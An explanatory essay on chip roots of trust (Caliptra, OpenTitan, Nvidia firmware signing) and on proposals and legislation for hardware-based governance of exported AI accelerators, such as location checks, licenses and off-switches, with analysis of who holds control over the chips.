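Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block of circuitry and firmware that chipmakers can build into processors, accelerators and storage devices. It started in the Open Compute Project, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia steer it. The specification, from the CHIPS Alliance (2024), requires two signatures on Caliptra's firmware, the vendor's and an owner's. Leaving aside some details of format, the rule for a firmware image x is:

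start x if V(x) ∧ O(x) ∧ [h is empty or H(kₓ) = h] ∧ v(x) ≥ m

V(x) means the vendor's signature is valid under a key whose hash the manufacturer burned into the chip. O(x) means the owner's signature is valid under the owner key kₓ, which comes in the same package as the firmware. H is the hash function, and h is the chip's stored hash of its owner's key. The last condition blocks old versions by comparing v(x), the image's version number, with m, the minimum the chip accepts.

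The condition in square brackets is important because, while h is empty, any key can produce the owner's signature, so the signature shows only that somebody signed.

| Who signed the firmware | No owner key stored (h is empty) | Owner's key stored |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and the actual owner | Starts | Starts |
| Vendor, also signing in the owner's place | Starts | Refused |
| Vendor, and a thief in the owner's place | Starts | Refused |
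| Owner alone | Refused | Refused |

The right-hand column shows an owner veto. The chip starts firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it, so either can refuse code, but neither can substitute other code alone. In the left-hand column the owner has no veto, even though the chip checks two signatures. A buyer who hears that a product supports "dual signing" still has to ask whether the product will store the buyer's key.

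A veto protects against leaks like the one behind PKfail, because an attacker who stole the vendor's key would still need the owner's. It also lets an owner refuse an unwanted function, such as one a government asked the vendor to add. But vendors usually combine changes in one image. If the same release fixes a security flaw, the owner has to take both or neither, as with Sony's update to the PlayStation 3. The owner also cannot fix a flaw that the vendor has decided to leave alone.

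The veto may also cover less than the whole chip. In the simpler of its two modes, Caliptra checks signatures only on its own firmware. It records hashes of the chip's other firmware, which other parts of the chip must check. Version 2.0, from July 2025, added a mode in which Caliptra also authorizes that other firmware. A buyer would need to know which mode the chipmaker chose.

Caliptra lets owners certify a chip's identity for attestation, an ability that the TPM's designers did not emphasize. The manufacturer certifies an identity key for each chip, but a buyer of new chips can add random data to produce a new identity, register it, and sign a certificate for it. The buyer can then check the chip's reports against that certificate instead of the manufacturer's, which protects against someone who copied the chip's original secret before delivery. The owner still cannot make the chip sign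 a false report, so this is not an Owner Override.

The hardware design and the firmware are open source, and each image carries the identifier of the source-code version it was built from. An owner with the staff to do so can read the changes before signing.

### How Caliptra remembers its owner

A chip needs somewhere to keep the owner's keys, and Caliptra's designers did not want to burn them into fuses. In the technical guide *Device Ownership Transfer*, the CHIPS Alliance explains how the chip can keep them in ordinary flash memory, which an attacker might be able to alter. The chip has a secret R that never leaves it and a counter n made of fuses, which can only go up. It derives a sealing key from the two and uses that key to compute a tag for the record of the owner's keys:

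Kₙ = KDF(R, n), and tag = HMAC(Kₙ, record)

KDF derives one key from another, and HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. The chip has a locked owner when the count is odd, but not when it is even.

Suppose a new chip has a fuse count of 0. When the first owner locks it, the chip seals the record with K₁ and burns a fuse, which raises the count to 1. At resale the chip burns another fuse, bringing the count to 2, and deletes the record. When the next owner locks the chip, the count rises to 3. If the first owner then wrote a saved copy of the old record back into the flash, the chip would compute K₃, get a different tag and reject the record. It would also reject a record copied from another chip, because R differs.

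Each cycle of lock and release uses two fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, the default of 256 fuses allows 128 cycles, and the recommended minimum of 64 allows 32. Either is more than enough for a server chip that changes owners a few times.

### The vendor's override key

An owner who loses the locking key can no longer release the chip or change its code-signing key. Hillier and Zhang therefore let the vendor release a locked chip during repair by signing the chip's challenge with the vendor's own key. An owner can turn this off when locking the chip, but only if the vendor offers that option.

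The technical guide for Caliptra describes the vendor's key as the "Highest privilege key in the system". In the reference design, the chip accepts an override only when the sealed record is damaged or missing, but someone with access to the board could meet this condition by damaging the record on purpose. The override returns the chip to its default state, in which the vendor's approval is enough, but it does not let the vendor impersonate the owner. An owner who checks attestations would see that the expected key was gone. A manufacturer can permanently disable the override by leaving the fuses for the vendor's key blank.

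This conflicts with another Open Compute Project document, *Hardware Secure Boot*, which a Microsoft engineer edited with contributors from Google, Facebook, Intel and others. Under that document, manufacturers "shall not maintain master unlock keys" or recovery keys of any kind, and where a device requires two signatures, neither may override the other. Without an override key, losing a key could make an expensive accelerator unusable, but an override key lets the manufacturer, or anyone who steals the key, bypass every customer's lock. The specifications leave the choice to the chipmaker, so two products that both support ownership transfer can differ on this point.

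### OpenTitan's alternative

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, gives the owner more control. The chip's maker signs a small first layer, and the owner signs everything above it, including the boot loader and the kernel. An owner can run new code in those upper layers without the maker's approval. Under the owner veto, the same code would need signatures from both the maker and the owner.

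The tradeoff is a more demanding handover. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the seller first signs a command that unlocks the chip. The buyer then creates keys for signing code, unlocking the chip and approving the next owner, and sends the public halves to the seller, who signs them. The chip verifies the signature and generates a new secret for the buyer's attestation identity. It keeps the seller's keys until the buyer's code has started successfully, in case the new keys are faulty.

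The maker may endorse a new owner in the seller's place, which is useful when a customer returns chips for resale. But the maker cannot unlock a chip that still has an owner, even if that owner loses the unlock key, so OpenTitan has no equivalent of the vendor override. A manufacturer can also build a version with a single fixed owner and no transfer, so open-source hardware does not guarantee that the buyer controls the keys.

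### Nvidia's signed firmware and the nouveau driver

Nvidia, whose engineers wrote the ownership-transfer specification, had been moving its graphics processors (GPUs) toward stricter vendor control. Volunteers and Linux companies had developed nouveau, the open-source Linux driver for those chips, by reverse-engineering the hardware and writing their own firmware for its small internal control processors. In September 2014, an Nvidia engineer told them that some functions of the new Maxwell generation would work only with firmware that Nvidia had signed (Ritger, 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). Ritger expected the list of restricted functions to grow slowly, and suspected that this would "not be the most popular decision".

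Dave Airlie, who maintains Linux's graphics code, tried to get graphics working on Nvidia's new chips without signed firmware and gave up. Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again* quotes his complaint that the restrictions went beyond what was needed to protect the computer from malicious firmware. He called the hardware "VERY open-source unfriendly".

Nvidia released signed firmware for the affected graphics cards in early 2016, well over a year after they went on sale. The firmware let nouveau draw 3D graphics but not change the chip's clock speed, as Phoronix reported in *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git*. GPUs start at a low speed and rely on the driver to raise it, so the cards ran far below their capacity. The next generation, Pascal, had the same problem. Herbst and Peres (2017) reported in *Nouveau Status update* that the graphics firmware had come a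 year after the chips' launch and that the power-management firmware was still missing, so nouveau could not control the fans or the clock speed. Owners could read and change every line of the driver but still not get the performance the cards were sold with, much as TiVo's customers had been limited with their recorders.

A change in Nvidia's design solved this problem. Newer GPUs contain a larger control processor, the GPU System Processor, and Nvidia moved much of its driver's work into that processor's firmware. In May 2022 the company published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. According to Airlie's conference talk *nouveau*, the firmware arrived in the same driver release, R515, and at first supported only data-center GPUs. Nvidia allows Linux distributions to ship it. LWN, reporting on Airlie's talk in 2023, noted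 that the kernel could at last run these GPUs at full speed.

Owners gained a good deal from this, but the published modules depend on the closed firmware, which only Nvidia can sign. While Nvidia made more of the driver readable, it also moved more of the driver's work into that firmware, which owners can neither read nor change.

### What a buyer of an accelerator can do

Many AI companies use Nvidia's H100 and B200 accelerators, which belong to its Hopper and Blackwell generations. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how GPUs of these generations start. A security processor on the GPU runs first, from permanent memory. The driver on the host computer gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, a signature and a public key. The security processor verifies and starts that firmware, which then verifies and starts the firmware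 for the GPU System Processor. The document describes no step at which a buyer installs a key or adds a signature. The buyer can change certain settings without new firmware, such as memory error correction and the mode that encrypts data in use.

Nvidia lets buyers enroll keys on its BlueField cards, which handle a server's network traffic and run their own operating system. Its instructions include the Machine Owner Key procedure that Linux users follow on PCs. That control applies to the card's operating system, and nothing comparable appears in the documentation of the GPU's start-up.

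A buyer can in practice refuse new GPU firmware, because administrators install the updates themselves. For racks of Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists bundles marked "prod-signed" and the tools for loading them. The host also supplies some of the GPU's firmware at each start, so whoever controls the host can keep using an older version that the chip still accepts. But each Nvidia driver needs matching firmware, so a buyer who keeps the old firmware must also keep the old driver. Such refusal is weaker than an owner veto, because it depends on the buyer keeping control of the host. As the kernel documentation describes it, the chip does not require the buyer's signature, so an intruder with enough access could load a version that Nvidia had signed but the buyer had rejected.

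Customers can partly check attestations without Nvidia's servers. In the switch systems that connect GPUs, Nvidia gives each component an identity key that only the component can use, with a chain of certificates ending at Nvidia's certificate authority. It publishes the certificates on a public web service. For GPUs, Nvidia runs an online service that checks attestation reports, and it also publishes a verifier that customers can run themselves. In normal use, the verifier downloads the expected measurements from Nvidia and checks with Nvidia's servers for withdrawn certificates. A data center without an internet connection could use saved copies, but it would miss later withdrawals. Either way, the buyer relies on Nvidia to certify which chips are genuine, whereas a buyer of a Caliptra-based chip could substitute its own certificate after delivery.

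AMD's case is less clear. Its Linux driver has been open source and part of the kernel since 2015, and a security processor on the GPU validates the closed firmware before loading it. In that respect, AMD's buyers are in roughly the same position as Nvidia's. The Caliptra specification lists AMD's server chips among the products committed to using Caliptra, which would give their buyers a mechanism for a veto, but it doesn't name AMD's Instinct accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation of the project's plans, includes GPUs among the intended devices but doesn't identify any that contain Caliptra. A buyer of AMD or Nvidia accelerators can't learn from either document whether a given model checks an owner's signature, or whether the vendor has kept an override key.

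Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in chips they design for their own clouds. Because each company is both vendor and owner of its chips, the owner's veto protects it mainly against thieves, intruders and dishonest suppliers. Customers who rent time on those chips get a key only if the company offers one.

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, was ramping into full production at the end of May 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). It encrypts the connections among all 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a rack, and VentureBeat reported that customers would be able to verify the protection cryptographically instead of relying on a cloud provider's contract. This helps a tenant who distrusts the cloud company, but not a company that owns the rack and wants to decide which firmware runs in it. The kernel documentation covers only Hopper and Blackwell, so it does not show whether Rubin will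 accept a buyer's key.

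## Proposals to govern AI chips through hardware, 2023 to 2026

A company that buys an Nvidia H100 has no documented way to add its own key to the chip's start-up process. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed that such chips be controlled with a key held by someone other than the buyer, usually a government, mainly to enforce export controls. The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in 2022, and smugglers have since moved them there through other countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

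Customs officers can inspect chips at the border but cannot track them afterward. A governed accelerator would have built-in functions that let a governing party verify or limit where or how the owner uses it.

### The case for rules inside the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only if they are broad, but that broad controls reduce American firms' sales and encourage other countries to build supply chains without those firms. If a chip could enforce the terms of its sale, a government could allow more sales and cut off only the buyers who broke the terms. The same functions might later help countries check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI training.

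The think tank CNAS proposes a hardened security module for every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where required, the chip had a current operating license. CNAS points out that much of this technology is already on sale. Its examples include the iPhone, which refuses unauthorized apps, and computer games that use a TPM to stop cheating. In both cases, a device enforces another party's rules on its owner.

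The module would also deny owners a veto over firmware. CNAS writes that if someone found a flaw, users "would have no choice but to update". There is a good reason for this, since a smuggler could otherwise keep the flawed version to escape the license. But a buyer who distrusted a new release would also have to install it or lose the use of the chip.

In January 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, published two designs. One was a license that a chip checks without a network connection. The other, called "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of chips. The owner could run models on such a chip but could not join thousands of chips into a machine for training a very large model. The researchers hoped that chips with such limits could be exempt from export controls.

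Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, went further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They want governments to track high-end AI chips much as they do fissile material. Their suggestions include firmware that locks a chip if it leaves its approved location or misses a periodic authorization.

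### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Satellite navigation works badly inside a data center, and an owner could feed the receiver a false signal. Most proposals for location verification therefore measure how long a chip takes to answer. A landmark, meaning a server whose position the governing party knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with an identity key that never leaves it. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d to the chip obeys

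d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the measured delay and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. The division by two accounts for the return trip.

Suppose a cloud company says that its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server timing their replies is in nearby Singapore. If a chip replies in 4 milliseconds, it is at most 300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 kilometers away, because the signal makes a round trip and cannot travel faster than light. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometers, so the chip could be in Shanghai, or it could still be in Johor on a congested network.

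Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a verifier who assumed fiber would get a limit of 400 kilometers in the 4-millisecond case. But a smuggler might use a faster radio link, so the larger limit, which assumes the speed of light, is the safe one.

Schoen's 2003 relay attack fails against this method. A smuggler could put a computer in Singapore to receive the landmark's challenge, but forwarding it to a chip in Shanghai and waiting for the signature would take at least 25 milliseconds. To defeat the check, the smuggler would have to copy the identity key out of the chip and sign in Singapore. The method therefore depends on the chip's owner being unable to read the key stored inside it.

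The owner can still refuse to answer a location check by unplugging the network or blocking the landmark. The result fits Schoen's phrase "highly suspicious 'No Comment'". The chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a person in Shanghai can log in to a machine in Johor.

### Licenses that run out

An operating license works without any connection to a landmark. CNAS compares it to the product key for a piece of proprietary software, except that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew it periodically. The chip stores the licensor's public key, its own identifier i and the serial number n of the last license it accepted. It accepts a new license L if

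S(L) ∧ id(L) = i ∧ n(L) > n

S(L) means that the licensor's signature on license L is valid. The chip identifier prevents an owner from using one license on many chips, and the serial number prevents reuse of an old license. Each license allows a certain amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down.

Counting work instead of days makes sense because an owner can tamper with any clock the chip has, as with PC firmware. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ cycles in 90 days. If smugglers take it the day after a 90-day renewal, they get 89 days of continuous use, or about half a year if they run it half the time. Shorter licenses would cut off smugglers sooner but also leave honest buyers less time to sort out a late renewal.

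The owner can carry the license file to the chip on a USB stick, so a secret laboratory or a bank could keep its machines off the internet. The licensor can't learn from the license check what the chip is computing or where it is. A regulator who approved every renewal request automatically would therefore also license smuggled chips. Before renewing a license, the licensor needs evidence such as an inspection or a location check.

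James Petrie, a researcher who has worked on several of these designs, argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic version to existing chips. The chip would need to verify firmware signatures, block older firmware and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. He judged from public documents that the H100 appeared to have all three. He acknowledged that the design would be vulnerable to physical attack, but thought that attacking thousands of chips reliably might be expensive.

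### Reports on workloads

CNAS proposes, under the heading "verification", that chips help their owners prove claims about their work, such as how much computation went into a model or which data trained it. The chip would do this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The owner would show the verifier a signed result without handing over the model or the data. This extends remote attestation to cover what a chip has done as well as the software it started.

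An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of them at full speed would reach the threshold in about 116 days. Each chip would have performed 10²² operations, so a verifier would have to add up the reports from all 10,000 chips to identify the run.

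A signed report can prove what one chip did, but not that the owner has no other chips. If the owner withheld reports from half the chips, the total would come to 5 × 10²⁵ and the run would appear legal. CNAS therefore says that its mechanisms would need a way to track who owns data-center chips, with inspections where necessary.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

If a single module checks a chip's licenses, an attacker can unlock the entire chip by disabling that module or cutting the wire that carries its output. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each accelerator. Each block generates its own random number and checks for a signed authorization that includes that number, so an attacker cannot reuse an old authorization.

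If 5,000 blocks each guarded an equal share of the chip's computing capacity, an attacker who spent weeks with a microscope defeating 50 of them would recover one percent of it. Petrie says manufacturers could make the blocks from standard circuit components. The design is a license with much stronger enforcement. The chip stops when authorizations stop arriving, so nobody has to send a shutdown command.

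That difference matters if someone steals a key. A thief with the key to a remote shutdown command could disable every chip that accepts the command. Stealing a license-signing key would let the thief defeat the controls by issuing licenses to smugglers, but not stop anyone else's chips. Those chips would still stop when their current licenses ran out if an attacker had disabled the licensing office or the licensor declined to renew.

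### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Governments may not know in 2026 what they will want to check in 2030. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, addresses this problem with a design usually called flexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the accelerator, monitor its use and enforce a set of rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both.

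A developer might, for example, promise another country not to deploy a model until it passes an agreed safety test. The guarantee processor could run the test and sign the result without disclosing the model. Other rules could limit the computation used in a training run. The rules are software, so the parties could change them without making new chips.

The flexHEG proposal would make the entire system open source, so that a buyer or a rival government could look for hidden functions. That would be much better than firmware only the vendor can read. Owners still could not change the rules, just as TiVo's customers could not run modified versions of its published source code on their recorders. Whoever is authorized to sign new rules would control the device, and a treaty could divide that power by requiring signatures from several governments.

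| Design | Key beyond the owner's reach | Who uses that key | What happens if the owner doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's identity key | The chip, when a landmark asks | The outsider sees no reply |
| Operating license | The license-signing key | The vendor or a regulator | The chip stops when the license runs out |
| Workload report | The chip's identity key, and the key that approves its measuring firmware | The chip and the vendor | The outsider gets no proof |
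| Embedded off-switch | The license-signing key | The vendor or a regulator | Every security block stops its part of the chip |
| flexHEG | The key that approves rules, and the guarantee processor's identity key | Whoever governs the rules | The guarantee processor can block the work |

### Objections

Lennart Heim, who helped write the RAND paper, mostly listed cautions in his own 2024 essay on the subject. He wrote that hardware mechanisms have the same limits as any attempt to govern AI through computing power, so a model trained by a more efficient method can fall below a threshold. They don't affect chips already sold without them, and they add code and keys in which attackers may find new flaws. He wanted anyone proposing a mechanism to explain how it would achieve a particular policy goal and why a simpler measure would not.

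A simpler measure is for America to rent AI chips to China instead of selling them, as Heim and Janet Egan argue it should in an article that CNAS published. An American cloud company that finds a customer breaking the rules can close the account without a hidden key or a tamper-resistant box, because it owns the machines. Chinese buyers who fear being cut off therefore have reason to prefer chips of their own.

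Supporters of the proposals take physical attack more seriously than any other objection. CNAS concedes that vendors do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. According to CNAS, if a buyer would cheat only in secret, it may be enough that tampering leaves a permanent mark for an inspector to find. Chips sold to a buyer who would cheat openly, such as a country that lets no inspectors in, would have to be close to tamper-proof. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work on hardware security.

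Later attacks suggest that this caution was right. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They attacked processors, not GPUs, but the lesson applies to any scheme that keeps a valuable key in hardware held by the person it restrains, and a smuggler who has paid millions of dollars for chips can afford much better equipment.

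### The Chip Security Act as its sponsors introduced it

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and House members from both parties introduced bills to make location verification compulsory. Republican Bill Huizenga's House bill, the *Chip Security Act*, would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before they were exported or moved between or within foreign countries. The requirement would not have applied to chips that stayed in the United States.

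Exporters would have had to report credible information that a product was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. They would also have had to report tampering, including attempts "to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" the location check. They would therefore have had to report an owner who turned the check off for innocent reasons, even if the chip had never left its approved building. The Secretary could also have kept a record of each exported product's location and current user.

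The bill ordered a one-year study of further mechanisms, including workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The study had to weigh the risk that such methods would introduce new vulnerabilities. If the Secretary found any of the mechanisms appropriate, Commerce would have had up to two more years to require them. The bill did not mention an off-switch, but it left open the possibility of requiring one, since disabling a smuggled chip is one way of modifying its functionality.

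Buyers also had an incentive, because annual reports were to recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carried the mechanisms. CNAS and RAND had proposed a similar bargain.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. The US government had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, although their bill had not passed Congress and did not require remote shutdown. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It published no technical evidence.

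Nvidia denied the charge. A few days later, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* stated that Nvidia's GPUs do not and should not have backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Some supporters of chip controls had pointed to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Nvidia replied that those are optional software features under the user's control.

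The company's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, with government agencies to hold copies of the keys so that investigators could read messages. Researchers soon found flaws, and few people bought it. The comparison fits a secret shutdown key well, since anyone who obtained the key could use it against every owner, but it fits a location check less well because a landmark server has no key that can decrypt the owner's data or stop the chip. CNAS had also ruled out secret monitoring and "back doors" in 2024, proposing openly declared licenses instead. That openness may matter little to a buyer whose chips stop when a foreign regulator withholds a license.

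Nvidia's distinction still gives a usable test, under which a feature is acceptable if the customer can decline it and controls it.

### Inspections, statements or pings

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days and calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce need choose only one of about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists statements by the company and timed pings.

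An audit doesn't take any key out of the owner's control, and Commerce could satisfy this version without any change to the chips. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections would give a dishonest owner time to move evidence off the site before the auditors arrived. She wants them to be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections. The criticism is fair, but surprise alone would not be enough, because an inspector counting GPUs in a rack can't tell whether they are the ones the exporter shipped without also checking serial numbers or, better, getting a signature from each chip.

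The amended bill includes a clause saying that it does not require a kill switch. This addresses the Chinese accusation as far as American law is concerned, but the clause does not forbid a kill switch. The chip's owner would install the location software and could stop it, and in that sense supporters are right that the owner would control it. But the owner would not control the identity key that makes the software's responses believable, or what a government does when the responses stop.

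The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could implement the safeguards, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and he is an interested party, but the physics of the timed ping is simple, and by then Nvidia was offering something similar.

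### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centers, later called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described it as opt-in software that customers would install themselves and that could not change a GPU's settings. Reuters reported that it could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia, quoted by Wccftech, repeated that its GPUs had "no kill switch", meaning no feature that let the company or a remote actor disable them.

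The software has two parts, each controlled by a different party. One is an agent, a small open-source program that the customer runs on each server. NVIDIA says customers can write sample output to a file to see what the agent collects. An owner could alter or delete the agent.

For attestation, the agent has the GPU sign measurements of its firmware and configuration, daily or on request, and sends them to Nvidia's online attestation service, where Nvidia decides which values pass. As with a TPM, the owner can withhold the signed measurements but cannot falsify them.

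Attestation is available for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US government was still allowing the H200 into China case by case in December 2026. For Hopper chips, the service can show what the agent reports, but no signature proves which chip the data came from.

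On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. More than 100,000 data-center GPUs already used it, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Bloomberg saw the program as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

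The software now only partly passes Nvidia's own test of August 2025. It has no kill switch, and customers still install an agent whose code they can read. But a neocloud in Malaysia can no longer decline it and keep buying from Nvidia on the same terms, and the evidence goes to a foreign government. The customer has never controlled the key that signs the evidence.

### The defense bill in December 2026

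Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy, every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach other measures to it. In July 2026 they moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China. The Chinese government called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) describe the Asia provisions of both versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

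The chip measures still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's description of this as his first signal of support. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defense bill. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the measures, wants every exported chip to carry a tag that reveals its destination.

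As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. According to reports, the chip-security part would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps that wording, the Commerce Department will decide whether the owner of an exported accelerator has to admit an auditor or let the chip respond to location checks.

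## What the earlier arguments imply for a buyer of governed AI accelerators

A company outside the United States that orders accelerators next year may have to accept location checks. Researchers have proposed designs that could add operating licenses, workload reports and firmware updates that the buyer cannot decline. The old arguments about PCs fit some of these functions much better than others. One way to see which is to ask who would hold each of the four powers over a computer: deciding what runs, replacing software, learning what is running and withdrawing permission later.

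### Four functions and four powers

The table assumes a chip like Nvidia's H100, on which the vendor signs the firmware and the buyer has no key.

| Function | Who decides what runs | Who can replace the firmware | Who learns what | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location report | The owner | The vendor | The governing party learns roughly where the chip is | Nobody, through the chip |
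| Operating license | The owner picks the jobs, but the licensor decides whether the chip works at all | The vendor | The licensor learns who asks for a renewal | The licensor, by not renewing |
| Workload report | The owner | The vendor, including the code that measures the work | A verifier learns what the owner agrees to show | Nobody, through the chip |
| Firmware update | The vendor approves the code, and the owner can usually put off installing it | The vendor | Whoever receives an attestation learns the version | The vendor, by raising the minimum version |

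A location report restricts the owner least, because the owner can still run any job and can decline to reply. Schoen's version of Owner Override would not help a smuggler, because a chip in Shanghai could sign false measurements but its reply would still arrive late. Borisov's version, which gives the owner the key, would defeat the check, because a smuggler could copy the key to a server in Singapore and reply from there. A vendor could therefore let owners misreport their software but not the chip's location.

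An operating license involves no report for the owner to falsify, so the nearest equivalent of an override is Schoen's original idea of 2002, which let an owner open data that a program had locked away. Applied to an accelerator, it would let the owner run the chip without a license by confirming her presence. A smuggler could do the same, so the license would no longer restrict anyone. A weaker version might suit both sides. For example, the chip could allow one 30-day emergency extension a year, then record it and disclose it at the next renewal. An honest buyer could then keep using the chip if a renewal came late, though a smuggler would also gain a month of use.

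An override on workload reports would let an owner who had used 10²⁶ operations sign a report showing half that number, so regulators could not rely on it. EFF conceded in 2003 that a computing project similarly could not trust volunteers who had an override. An override would also let a cloud company falsely tell a tenant that a model had stayed inside a protected area, so a company that wants tenants to believe its reports has its own reason to do without one.

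Control of firmware updates matters most, because new firmware can change the other three functions. A chip that only reports its location today could need a license after an update, and an assurance that it has no kill switch holds only until the holder of the signing key adds one. For accelerator buyers, the equivalent of an override would be the right to install their own code, which OpenTitan gives owners above the first layer. This need not defeat a location check if the identity key sits in a separate block of the chip that the owner's code cannot read. The chip would run the owner's code and report truthfully that it was not running the vendor's firmware. PC owners in 2003 could already run what they liked, and Schoen wanted them to be able to conceal it. Accelerator buyers would gain a good deal from being able to run their own code, even if they could not conceal it.

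### Ten thousand exported chips

Suppose a vendor exports 10,000 chips, smugglers divert 100 of them, and every chip must answer a location check. Of the 9,900 chips still in place, 300 fail to answer because of maintenance or network faults. None of the diverted chips can give a satisfactory reply. An inspector who follows up every failure must look for 400 chips and will discover that 100 are gone.

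If every holder then gets an override that can falsify a chip's location, honest holders won't need it, but the smugglers will all use it, since they acquired the chips expecting to hide them. The inspector's list shrinks to the 300 faulty cases, all of which are where they should be, and detections fall from 100 to zero. The inspector would do better to ignore the check and visit 300 chips at random, which would expose three of the missing ones on average.

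The same arithmetic gave a different result for the bank whose customers' PCs had viruses. Leaving aside Schoen's relay attack, an override hid only about 10 of the 100 infections, because the customers who could use it to conceal an infection were the victims. By contrast, whoever diverts a chip through a front company is also able to conceal the diversion.

Theft from an honest buyer is an exception, because the thieves would have the chips but not the buyer's credentials. If they stole 10 of the 100 chips, the check would still expose those ten, though the buyer would probably have already reported them stolen.

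A location check can also miss short moves even when its data is truthful. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At the speed of light, 20 miles adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. A smuggler could move chips from an approved hall to an unapproved building across town with little risk of detection.

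The location check also doesn't detect remote use. In his opening statement at Huang's hearing, Senator Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass the check if they were where the exporter had sent them. A buyer whose chips all pass should therefore expect governments to ask for more than a location check.

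### How a chip buyer differs from a PC owner

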